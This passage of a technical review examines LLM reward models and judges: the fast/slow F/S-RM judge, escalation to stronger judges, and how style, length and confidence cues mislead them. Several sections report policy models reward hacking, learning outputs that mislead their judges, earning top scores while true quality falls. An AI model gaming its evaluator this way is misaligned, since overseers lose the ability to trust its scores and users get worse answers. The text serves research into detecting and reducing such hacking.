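To guarantee more, a method needs information beyond the preference labels. It might use pairs of responses that researchers know differ only in length, or datasets in which the relationship between length and quality varies but raters' standards don't. Both are practical for length because a program can count words. Correcting for agreement with the user is harder because someone has to know whether the user is right, and labels from raters who share the user's misconception don't contain that information.

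## Can one model be trained to judge both quickly and deliberately?

Passing uncertain cases from a direct judge to a reasoning judge usually requires two models, but F/S-RM does both jobs with one. It first gives a one-token verdict, and if its confidence is low, it reasons in writing and gives a second verdict. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built it from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They call the modes fast and slow thinking, after dual-process theory, but the names describe only how the model produces its verdicts, not what the verdicts are based on.

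### Training the two modes

Both modes use the same prompt, which contains a question and two responses, A and B. It tells the model to answer "A" or "B" if it is confident and "tie" if it needs to reason first.

The first training stage uses 20,000 preference pairs, nearly three-quarters of them from chat, to train the model to give a quick verdict. The loss has two terms. The first is a Bradley–Terry loss that uses the model's outputs for the two letters in place of reward scores, so it falls as the output for the correct letter rises relative to the other. The second, −ln(P(A) + P(B)), penalises probability on any other token. If the model gives A a probability of 0.55 and B 0.43, this term is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. Unlike a scalar reward model, the resulting direct judge reads both responses together, so their order can affect its verdict.

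The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning. A program adds "tie" to the end of the prompt, and the model then compares the responses in writing and finishes with A or B. It does this eight times for each pair. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Training subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one and divides by their standard deviation. If six verdicts are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right verdict gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The reward doesn't depend on the reasons given, as in the verdict-only training that made rationales worse in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*.

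The prompt offers "tie" as an option, but the first stage penalises the model for giving that word any probability. In practice, the program determines when the model should reason and inserts the word itself.

### Deciding when to reason

The program uses two measures of confidence. The first, which Wu and colleagues call intuition confidence, is the difference between the probabilities of the two letters. For example, probabilities of 0.55 and 0.43 give a confidence of 0.12.

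The second measure, token confidence, reflects how much probability the model gives to tokens other than A and B. It averages the negative log-probabilities of the 20 most probable of these tokens, so a lower value means the model gives them more probability. In the first example, the tokens other than A and B have a total probability of 0.02. If the 20 tokens shared this equally, each would have a probability of 0.001, and token confidence would be −ln 0.001, or about 6.9.

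Wu and colleagues set each threshold to the average value of its measure over the training pairs that the fast mode judged correctly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the thresholds were 0.642 and 15.108. The example falls below both, so the model reasons. If A and B together have nearly all the probability, the first threshold corresponds to a split of about 82% to 18%.

If the thresholds were the same throughout, the model probably reasoned whenever either measure was low, although the paper says it does so only when both are. Requiring both to be low should trigger reasoning less often than using either measure alone, and so save more tokens. But using both saved fewer tokens than using either alone in all six combinations of model size and benchmark. On RewardBench, the larger model saved 39.1% of tokens with both measures, 57.7% with only the first and 42.9% with only the second.

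### What the combined model gains

For the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy and savings were:

| Benchmark | Fast only | Slow only | Hybrid | Fast verdicts accepted | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 46.4% | 39.1% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 22.3% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 8.4% | 6.2% |

The hybrid almost matched the slow mode while using 22.5% fewer tokens on average. A fast verdict took about 0.12 seconds and a slow one 27 seconds, so nearly all the savings come from cases where the model skips reasoning, and JudgeBench has few of these.

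Wu and colleagues suggest that the hybrid beat the slow mode on JudgeBench because reasoning sometimes leads the model to overthink. As evidence, they cite 127 of the 700 verdicts, which the fast mode got right and the slow mode got wrong. But the hybrid beat the slow mode by only 0.6 points, or four verdicts.

Reasoning helped most on problems the judge could work through. On JudgeBench, it raised accuracy from 58.6% to 77.6% on logic puzzles and from 67.9% to 81.0% on programming, but lowered it from 62.6% to 61.9% on knowledge questions. On RM-Bench, it added 13.7 points in mathematics and only 1.2 in chat. Other judges show the same pattern, so F/S-RM's slow mode seems to benefit from reasoning as they do.

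### How independent the modes are

Wu and colleagues tested the fast mode before and after the reinforcement learning that trained the slow mode. The fast mode's accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points on any benchmark, for either model size, so teaching the model to reason did not noticeably harm its quick verdicts. Individual verdicts may still have changed, since two versions can be equally accurate but make different mistakes.

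The slow mode depends more on the fast one. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the larger model's slow accuracy was 87.6% on RewardBench, 83.4% on RM-Bench and 70.7% on JudgeBench. Including that stage raised these scores by 4.3, 4.8 and 1.7 points. For the smaller model, the main benefit was reliability. It scored 69.4% on JudgeBench with the first stage but only 55.1% without it, often because it failed to reach a verdict.

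Wu and colleagues conclude that quick judgement provides a foundation for reasoning. But the two-stage model also had more training on preference labels, which could have helped whatever form that training took. Part of what the slow mode learned from those labels may be the raters' liking for shallow cues.

The two modes also share the activations computed from the responses. The slow prompt is the fast prompt plus one token, "tie", and the model computes activations from left to right, so all activations before that token are identical in both modes. F/S-RM stores the activations from the fast verdict and continues from them. If these activations encode that one response is longer, that information is equally available to both modes.

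Other language models that can switch reasoning on and off do not fully separate the two modes. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens per problem from a mathematics competition when told not to think, compared with 11,394 when told to think. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) attributes this leakage of reasoning into the non-thinking mode partly to the feed-forward layers that the modes share. It separates the modes in the architecture, which shortens the non-thinking answers. Reinforcement learning can increase the leakage. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), a single training step that rewarded only correct answers moved Qwen3-8B towards its thinking mode. F/S-RM's fast mode stops after one token, which rules out visible leakage and may help explain why its accuracy was so stable.

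A similar design keeps the first verdict in the model's context while it reasons. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to give a one-token verdict and then, if unsure, to reflect and give a final one. The model could simply use the reflection to defend its first verdict. To discourage this, they trained on every pair twice, once with A forced as the first verdict and once with B. The reward depended only on the final verdict, +1 if right and −1 if wrong, so a model that always repeated the first verdict would average zero. F/S-RM avoids the problem by replacing the first verdict with "tie", so the context never shows which response the model had favoured.

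### When a cue makes the model confident

Both designs rely on the model being unsure when it is wrong. A shallow cue can make the model confident in a wrong verdict, and the model then never reasons about it.

Suppose the content of two responses gives the right one a small advantage of 0.4 in log-odds, and the model adds 2 for the response with the more elaborate style. Using only F/S-RM's first measure and its threshold of 0.642, the outcomes would be:

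| More elaborate response | Log-odds of the right response | Its probability | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | Accepts a correct verdict |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | Reasons |
| The wrong one | −1.6 | 0.17 | 0.66 | Accepts a wrong verdict |

The model's reading of the content is equally weak in all three rows, but it reasons only when the cue is absent. If the cue added 0.5 instead of 2, the log-odds in the last row would be −0.1 and the confidence 0.05, so the model would reason. Triggering reasoning when confidence is low can therefore catch a weak cue that conflicts with the content but miss a strong one.

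Setting the threshold on training data does not solve this. If elaborate responses usually won in that data, the model was often both confident and correct when it judged by style, and those cases help determine how much confidence counts as safe.

F/S-RM's errors show how often its confident verdicts are wrong, but not why. Across the three benchmarks, the larger model accepted 5,687 fast verdicts, of which 214 were wrong. The slow mode would have corrected 64 of these, but it got the other 150 wrong. At its average error rate for each benchmark, it would have got only about 23 of the 214 wrong. Some of the overlap may come from incorrect labels or facts the model doesn't know, but it would also arise if the same cue misled both modes.

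Zhu and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, accepting the first verdict only if one letter was about 148 times as probable as the other. CAMEL still scored 2.3 points lower on RM-Bench and 2.5 points lower on JudgeBench than when it always reflected, so on balance reflection would have improved even those very confident verdicts.

### F/S-RM on conflict pairs

RM-Bench should show whether style causes these errors, because its easy, normal and hard comparisons differ in which response has the richer style. The results for the larger F/S-RM model are surprising:

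| Mode | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 79.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| Slow | 89.5% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Hybrid | 89.0% | 87.7% | 87.0% |

At face value, the fast mode has no preference for elaborate responses and the slow mode has a slight one, which would be the opposite of what you'd expect from their names. It would also be surprising for a model trained mostly on Skywork's preference data, since Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter reward model did far worse on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones.

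The number of verdicts points to another possible explanation for the flat results. Wu and colleagues count 5,970 verdicts for RewardBench and 700 for JudgeBench, exactly twice the number of pairs in each, so they probably ran every pair in both orders. For RM-Bench they count 7,962, which is 1,327 prompts in both orders with three pairs each instead of the usual nine. If the two responses in each of those pairs had the same style, no pair would set style against correctness. The three columns would then mean something different, and flat results would be unsurprising. The counts don't show which pairs were used, so the flat results are weak evidence that F/S-RM resists the influence of style.

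Results on the same benchmark partly motivate F/S-RM. Wu and colleagues observe that scalar reward models do better on its easy comparisons and generative ones do better on its hard comparisons, and they take this as a sign of complementary strengths. But scalar models' tendency to score elaborate responses higher, which hurts them on the hard comparisons, may also explain their advantage on the easy ones.

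### Escalating to a different model

Systems that use two models provide better evidence about conflict pairs. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) paired an 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The reward model compares two responses directly and returns an uncertainty score, which rises as the pair's activations differ more from those in its training data. Only pairs with high uncertainty go to DeepSeek-R1, so a close verdict on a familiar kind of pair stays with the reward model. Xu and colleagues reason that such a pair may be close because people disagree about it, which a stronger judge can't resolve.

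At the most generous setting they tested, the reward model passed 44.1% of RM-Bench comparisons to R1:

| Comparisons | Reward model alone | Uncertain pairs to R1 | Random pairs to R1 | R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 86.9% | 81.3% | 91.3% |
| Hard | 44.9% | 65.3% | 59.1% | 78.9% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty beat choosing them at random at all three difficulty levels, but its share of the possible gain fell from 94% on easy comparisons to 77% on normal ones and 60% on hard ones. Many of the hard pairs that R1 could have corrected evidently resembled the reward model's training data. We would expect this if the objection is right, since long, well-formatted responses are common in preference data whether or not they are correct.

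Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found a milder version of the problem when Jev, the single-pass decision model, was the first judge and GPT-6 Astra the second. They counted a verdict as confident if its probability, averaged over both orders, was at least 0.9. On 500 RM-Bench prompts, 1.5% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong on easy pairs and 7.9% on hard ones. Jev's confidence was also a poorer guide to correctness on hard pairs. Given one correct and one incorrect verdict, Jev was more confident in the correct one 76% of the time, compared with 87% on easy pairs.

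Even so, escalation recovered most of the lost accuracy. Jev alone was right on about 77% of the hard pairs, GPT-6 on 90.1%, and the two together on 89.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 removed the remaining difference, but GPT-6 then judged 76% of the hard pairs. The contrast with Xu and colleagues' router fits the calculation above, because their reward model preferred elaborate responses far more strongly than Jev did. The two systems also measure uncertainty differently, so the size of the bias may not be the only reason for the contrast.

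A well-calibrated judge can still be confidently wrong on the few pairs where a cue is misleading. Calibration means that, for example, 90% of the verdicts to which the judge gives a probability of 0.9 are right, and this can be true over a whole test set despite those errors. In Subramanian's tests, Jev's probabilities were within about two percentage points of its accuracy on average, but it still preferred elaborate answers.

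Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026) tested eight decision models with a range of cues and reached the same conclusion about calibration. Most cues mainly changed verdicts the model had been unsure about, and escalation would catch many of those. But rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although part of that fall may be reasonable.

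One advantage of a separate second judge is that its errors can differ more from the first judge's. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors, or 80%. F/S-RM's slow mode corrected between 55% and 73% of its fast mode's errors there, though two of Wu and colleagues' tables are inconsistent about the exact number. GPT-6 is far stronger than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 used for F/S-RM, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from having separate weights.

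The cost of using a second judge depends on the task. Li and colleagues fixed their procedure in advance and tested it on 570 new pairs with objectively correct answers. The combined system had the same accuracy as GPT-6 alone, 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

### Whether shallow cues stay in the fast mode

F/S-RM and CAMEL show that one set of weights can judge in two ways, and that a model can switch between them with little loss of accuracy. The slow procedure can still rely on shallow cues, as the fast one does. F/S-RM's two modes process the responses with identical activations, and they share most of their confident errors. Reasoning does not remove a preference for style in other judges either. R1 alone was still 15 points less accurate on Xu and colleagues' hard comparisons than on the easy ones.

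A direct test would run F/S-RM in each mode on all nine RM-Bench comparisons for every prompt. If cues mainly affected the fast mode, the gap between easy and hard comparisons should be large in that mode and close to zero in the slow mode. Researchers could also report results separately for the pairs that the model normally judges in fast mode alone.

The shared reading allows a more precise experiment. Researchers could subtract a direction for length from the activations before "tie" and then let each mode finish. If only the fast verdicts changed, the slow verdicts would not have depended on that direction. If both changed in the same way, the slow mode would have been using the same cue, even if its written reasoning looked careful.

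## What happens when a model is trained on each kind of verdict?

A judge is tested on existing responses, but training a policy model on its scores searches for new responses that the judge scores highly. A mistake that hardly affects the judge's test results can therefore come to dominate the policy model's behaviour.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Developers often add a penalty that discourages the policy model from moving far from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of this penalty, the ideal result of training gives each response a probability proportional to

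starting probability × exp(score/β).

Suppose one response in 1,000 has a feature that leads the judge to wrongly score it 9, while every other response gets 5. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of such a response by exp(4/0.5), or about 2,981, so its share rises from 0.1% to about 75%. A test set of 738 responses from the starting model would contain no such response about half the time, and finding one would barely change the judge's measured accuracy.

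Doubling all the judge's scores would raise the share above 99.9%. It wouldn't change how any two responses rank, so a benchmark that only counts correct rankings would give the same result for both sets of scores.

Researchers need a standard of quality that stays fixed during training to measure this effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When a policy model was trained using one of these imitations, its score from the gold model first rose and then fell as it moved away from its starting behaviour. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this result the closest precedent for its own work.

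Length is a familiar example of a cue that training can exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, a policy model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its score by writing longer responses. Response length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. This fits the idea that reward models rely on length partly because they misjudge content, although the two reward models may have differed in more than size.

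### Direct and reasoning judges in training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a similar design to compare direct and reasoning judges. Their reference judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores. The direct judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

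The researchers trained three policy models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. During training, they had both the training judge and the reference judge score the policy models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

The two kinds of judge looked similar on a fixed test set of 738 examples. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge using Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. The 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8, the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9.

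The two kinds of judge produced clearly different results when used for training. With direct judges of every size, most policy models eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With larger direct judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Liu and colleagues also tried penalising the policy model for moving away from its starting behaviour, using the largest direct judge, but none of the four penalty strengths they tested prevented the fall.

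When policy models were trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The researchers inspected the responses and found that the high scores came from outputs that misled the judges, not from better answers. Policy models therefore learned to hack both kinds of judge, but the hacking was visible in the reference judge's scores only with the direct judges.

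The researchers also varied how they trained the judges:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the policy models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
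| Reasoning, 8B, low effort | 79.9 | Fell most among the three effort levels |
| Reasoning, 8B, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| Reasoning, 4B, high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Giving the direct judge rubrics did not make up for its lack of reasoning. The reference judge wrote criteria for each prompt, and the direct judge used them both when it learned to score and when it scored the policy models during their training. The rubrics gave it the highest agreement in the table, but the policy models trained with it still learned to exploit it.

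Training with a reasoning judge led to high scores from the reference judge only if the reasoning judge had first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. When the researchers skipped this imitation stage and trained reasoning judges only by reinforcement learning, the policy models' scores followed much the same pattern as with direct judges. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, skipping imitation lowered agreement by less than a point but completely changed the result of policy training.

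More reasoning also helped. The low-, medium- and high-effort judges averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning. The low-effort judge had less training data than the others, which may explain part of its poor result.

The same contrast appeared in a smaller experiment with judges that compare two responses. This time the judges also differed noticeably on the fixed test, where the reasoning judge matched the reference judge's choice on 94.8% of pairs and the direct judge on 90.0%.

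### When the reference judge makes the same mistakes

Policy models trained on reasoning judges may have scored so well because reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. Alternatively, imitating the reference judge's reasoning may give the smaller judge the same weaknesses, so that whatever misleads one also misleads the other. A direct judge has more weaknesses that the reference judge doesn't share, and when a policy model exploits those, the reference judge gives it lower scores.

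The importance of imitation supports shared weaknesses as the explanation. Policy models also improved only slightly by the reference judge's standard when they were trained with an ordinary Qwen3-4B judge, which reasoned but had not been trained on the reference judge's output. But there is also some evidence that reasoning made exploitation harder. Policy models reached high scores from the low-effort judge sooner than from the medium-effort one. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, also allowed a higher peak and a less severe decline than the direct judge of the same size.

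The reference judge's scores can't settle this, because it was itself misled. Liu and colleagues had already put a warning in its prompt about attempts to manipulate the score, and further changes to the prompt did not solve the problem. Using another language model as the reference may not solve it either. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 gave the Llama policy model trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 89.6% for creative writing, close to the 92.4% it gave OpenAI's o3. The same policy model scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

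Problems with known answers let researchers check a judge's verdicts independently. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that during ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate. The reward kept rising even as the policy model gave fewer correct answers. Training with debate, in which models argue before a judge, kept the judge's accuracy stable for much longer. Known answers would also show whether a reasoning judge improves a policy model or only teaches it to satisfy the reference judge, but they aren't available for creative writing or most advice. For those tasks, researchers could ask people to compare samples from different stages of training, although a response that misleads a model might mislead a person too.

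### What a fixed test set misses

Two reasoning judges with nearly the same test accuracy can also have opposite effects in training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They were 87.9% and 88.5% accurate on RewardBench 2, and differed by less than a point on two other benchmarks. Each was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy model, and the reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy model trained on Qwen3-14B's verdicts improved on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the one trained on RRM-32B's verdicts collapsed.

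The judges' rationales differed much more than their verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference rationale for each pair and checked whether each judge had identified the decisive reasons. Among the pairs the judges got right on RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B's rationale failed this check 20.1% of the time and RRM-32B's failed 36.7% of the time. A judge that often prefers the right response because of its bullet points would do well on the benchmark but train a policy model to write bullet points. But there were only two judges, so other differences between them could explain the outcome, and a rationale may not show what decided a verdict.

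The same check gives another reason to be cautious about using gpt-oss-120b as a reference. The model chose the labelled response in 76.5% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, but its rationale failed the check in 37.9% of those cases. The 37.9% figure depends on Gemini's judgment of which reasons matter, so it has a similar limitation.

Benchmark accuracy still gives some indication of how well a reward model will perform in use. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. They used each one to choose the best of several responses and to train a policy model, then measured the results with the other reward models. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance at choosing responses and 0.61 with performance in training. Choosing responses is closer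 to what a benchmark tests, because the model that writes them doesn't change. Malik and colleagues describe high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good training.

Different test items may also help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with performance in both uses than other benchmarks' scores do. But no set of responses collected in advance can include every kind of response a policy model will produce during training.

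### When correcting one cue strengthens another

This limitation also affects attempts to remove shallow cues. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for one cue, such as length, can redirect training towards another, such as a confident tone. They call this reward bias substitution. Because cues are correlated, reducing the reward for one changes which combinations of features score highest.

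Their proof uses a simple case with three features, which we can call length, confidence and correctness. The reward model adds them with equal weights, although only correctness matters. Each feature has variance 1 and a normal distribution in the starting model's responses. Training then shifts a feature's average by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the trained model's average for any other feature by

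−(covariance of that feature with length)/β.

The first four rows below are the cases in the proof, with β = 1 and a value of 0.1 where the proof allows any small positive number. The last row is an additional case.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
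| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and test set. Only the starting model differs, so researchers can't use any score computed on that test set to predict which row's outcome will occur, even if they know the true quality of every test response.

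In the proof's example of substitution, confidence falls, which is odd because the word implies that training moves towards confidence. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another cue, up or down, as redirection, and they call it substitution if quality doesn't improve. For training to increase confidence, shorter responses must tend to be more confident, as in the last row, and this is plausible because hedging adds words.

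The result also depends on testing the judge with responses from a different source. If the test responses come from the starting model and β is known, researchers can reweight them by exp(score/β) to estimate what training would produce. This estimate is unreliable when training favours responses the starting model rarely writes, as in the one-in-1,000 example.

### An experiment with a length penalty

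To test for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps. They then measured the policy model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without listing options. For TriviaQA, the policy model also stated the probability that its answer was correct.

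| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance of greater confidence in a correct answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy model became less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged. This suggests that the penalty caused the shift, but the 4-point changes were small enough to be chance.

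The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of harm than of substitution. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, with 15 points coming from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. The researchers did not check whether the reward model rewarded confidence more after the correction, or whether the policy model refused more questions. Results also varied widely between runs, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at the highest penalty was 29 to 52%.

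Agreement with the user was another possible substitute. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The responses that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could encourage agreement. But in the training experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the policy model abandoned its answers when a user questioned them.

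Published corrections can also make a reward model worse at choosing responses. Lamparth and colleagues used the same five reward models and best-of-64 test as *One Bias After Another*, and compared choices on general requests with and without a correction, using a length-adjusted win rate. The regression that subtracts the average score at each length made choices worse for two reward models and better for two, with no clear change for one. Removing a length direction from the activations improved four models' choices, but the fifth model's corrected choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with its original ones. These comparisons did not track other cues, so they can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

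Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution, in which the policy model shifts to other cues. Twelve reported better results from the policy model but did not adequately track its use of other cues. The methods may still have worked. To check, they recommend using the corrected reward model in a short training run, or to choose among many responses, with at least two different starting models. Researchers would measure correctness separately and record changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user. Even then, training could have shifted the model towards a cue that nobody measured.
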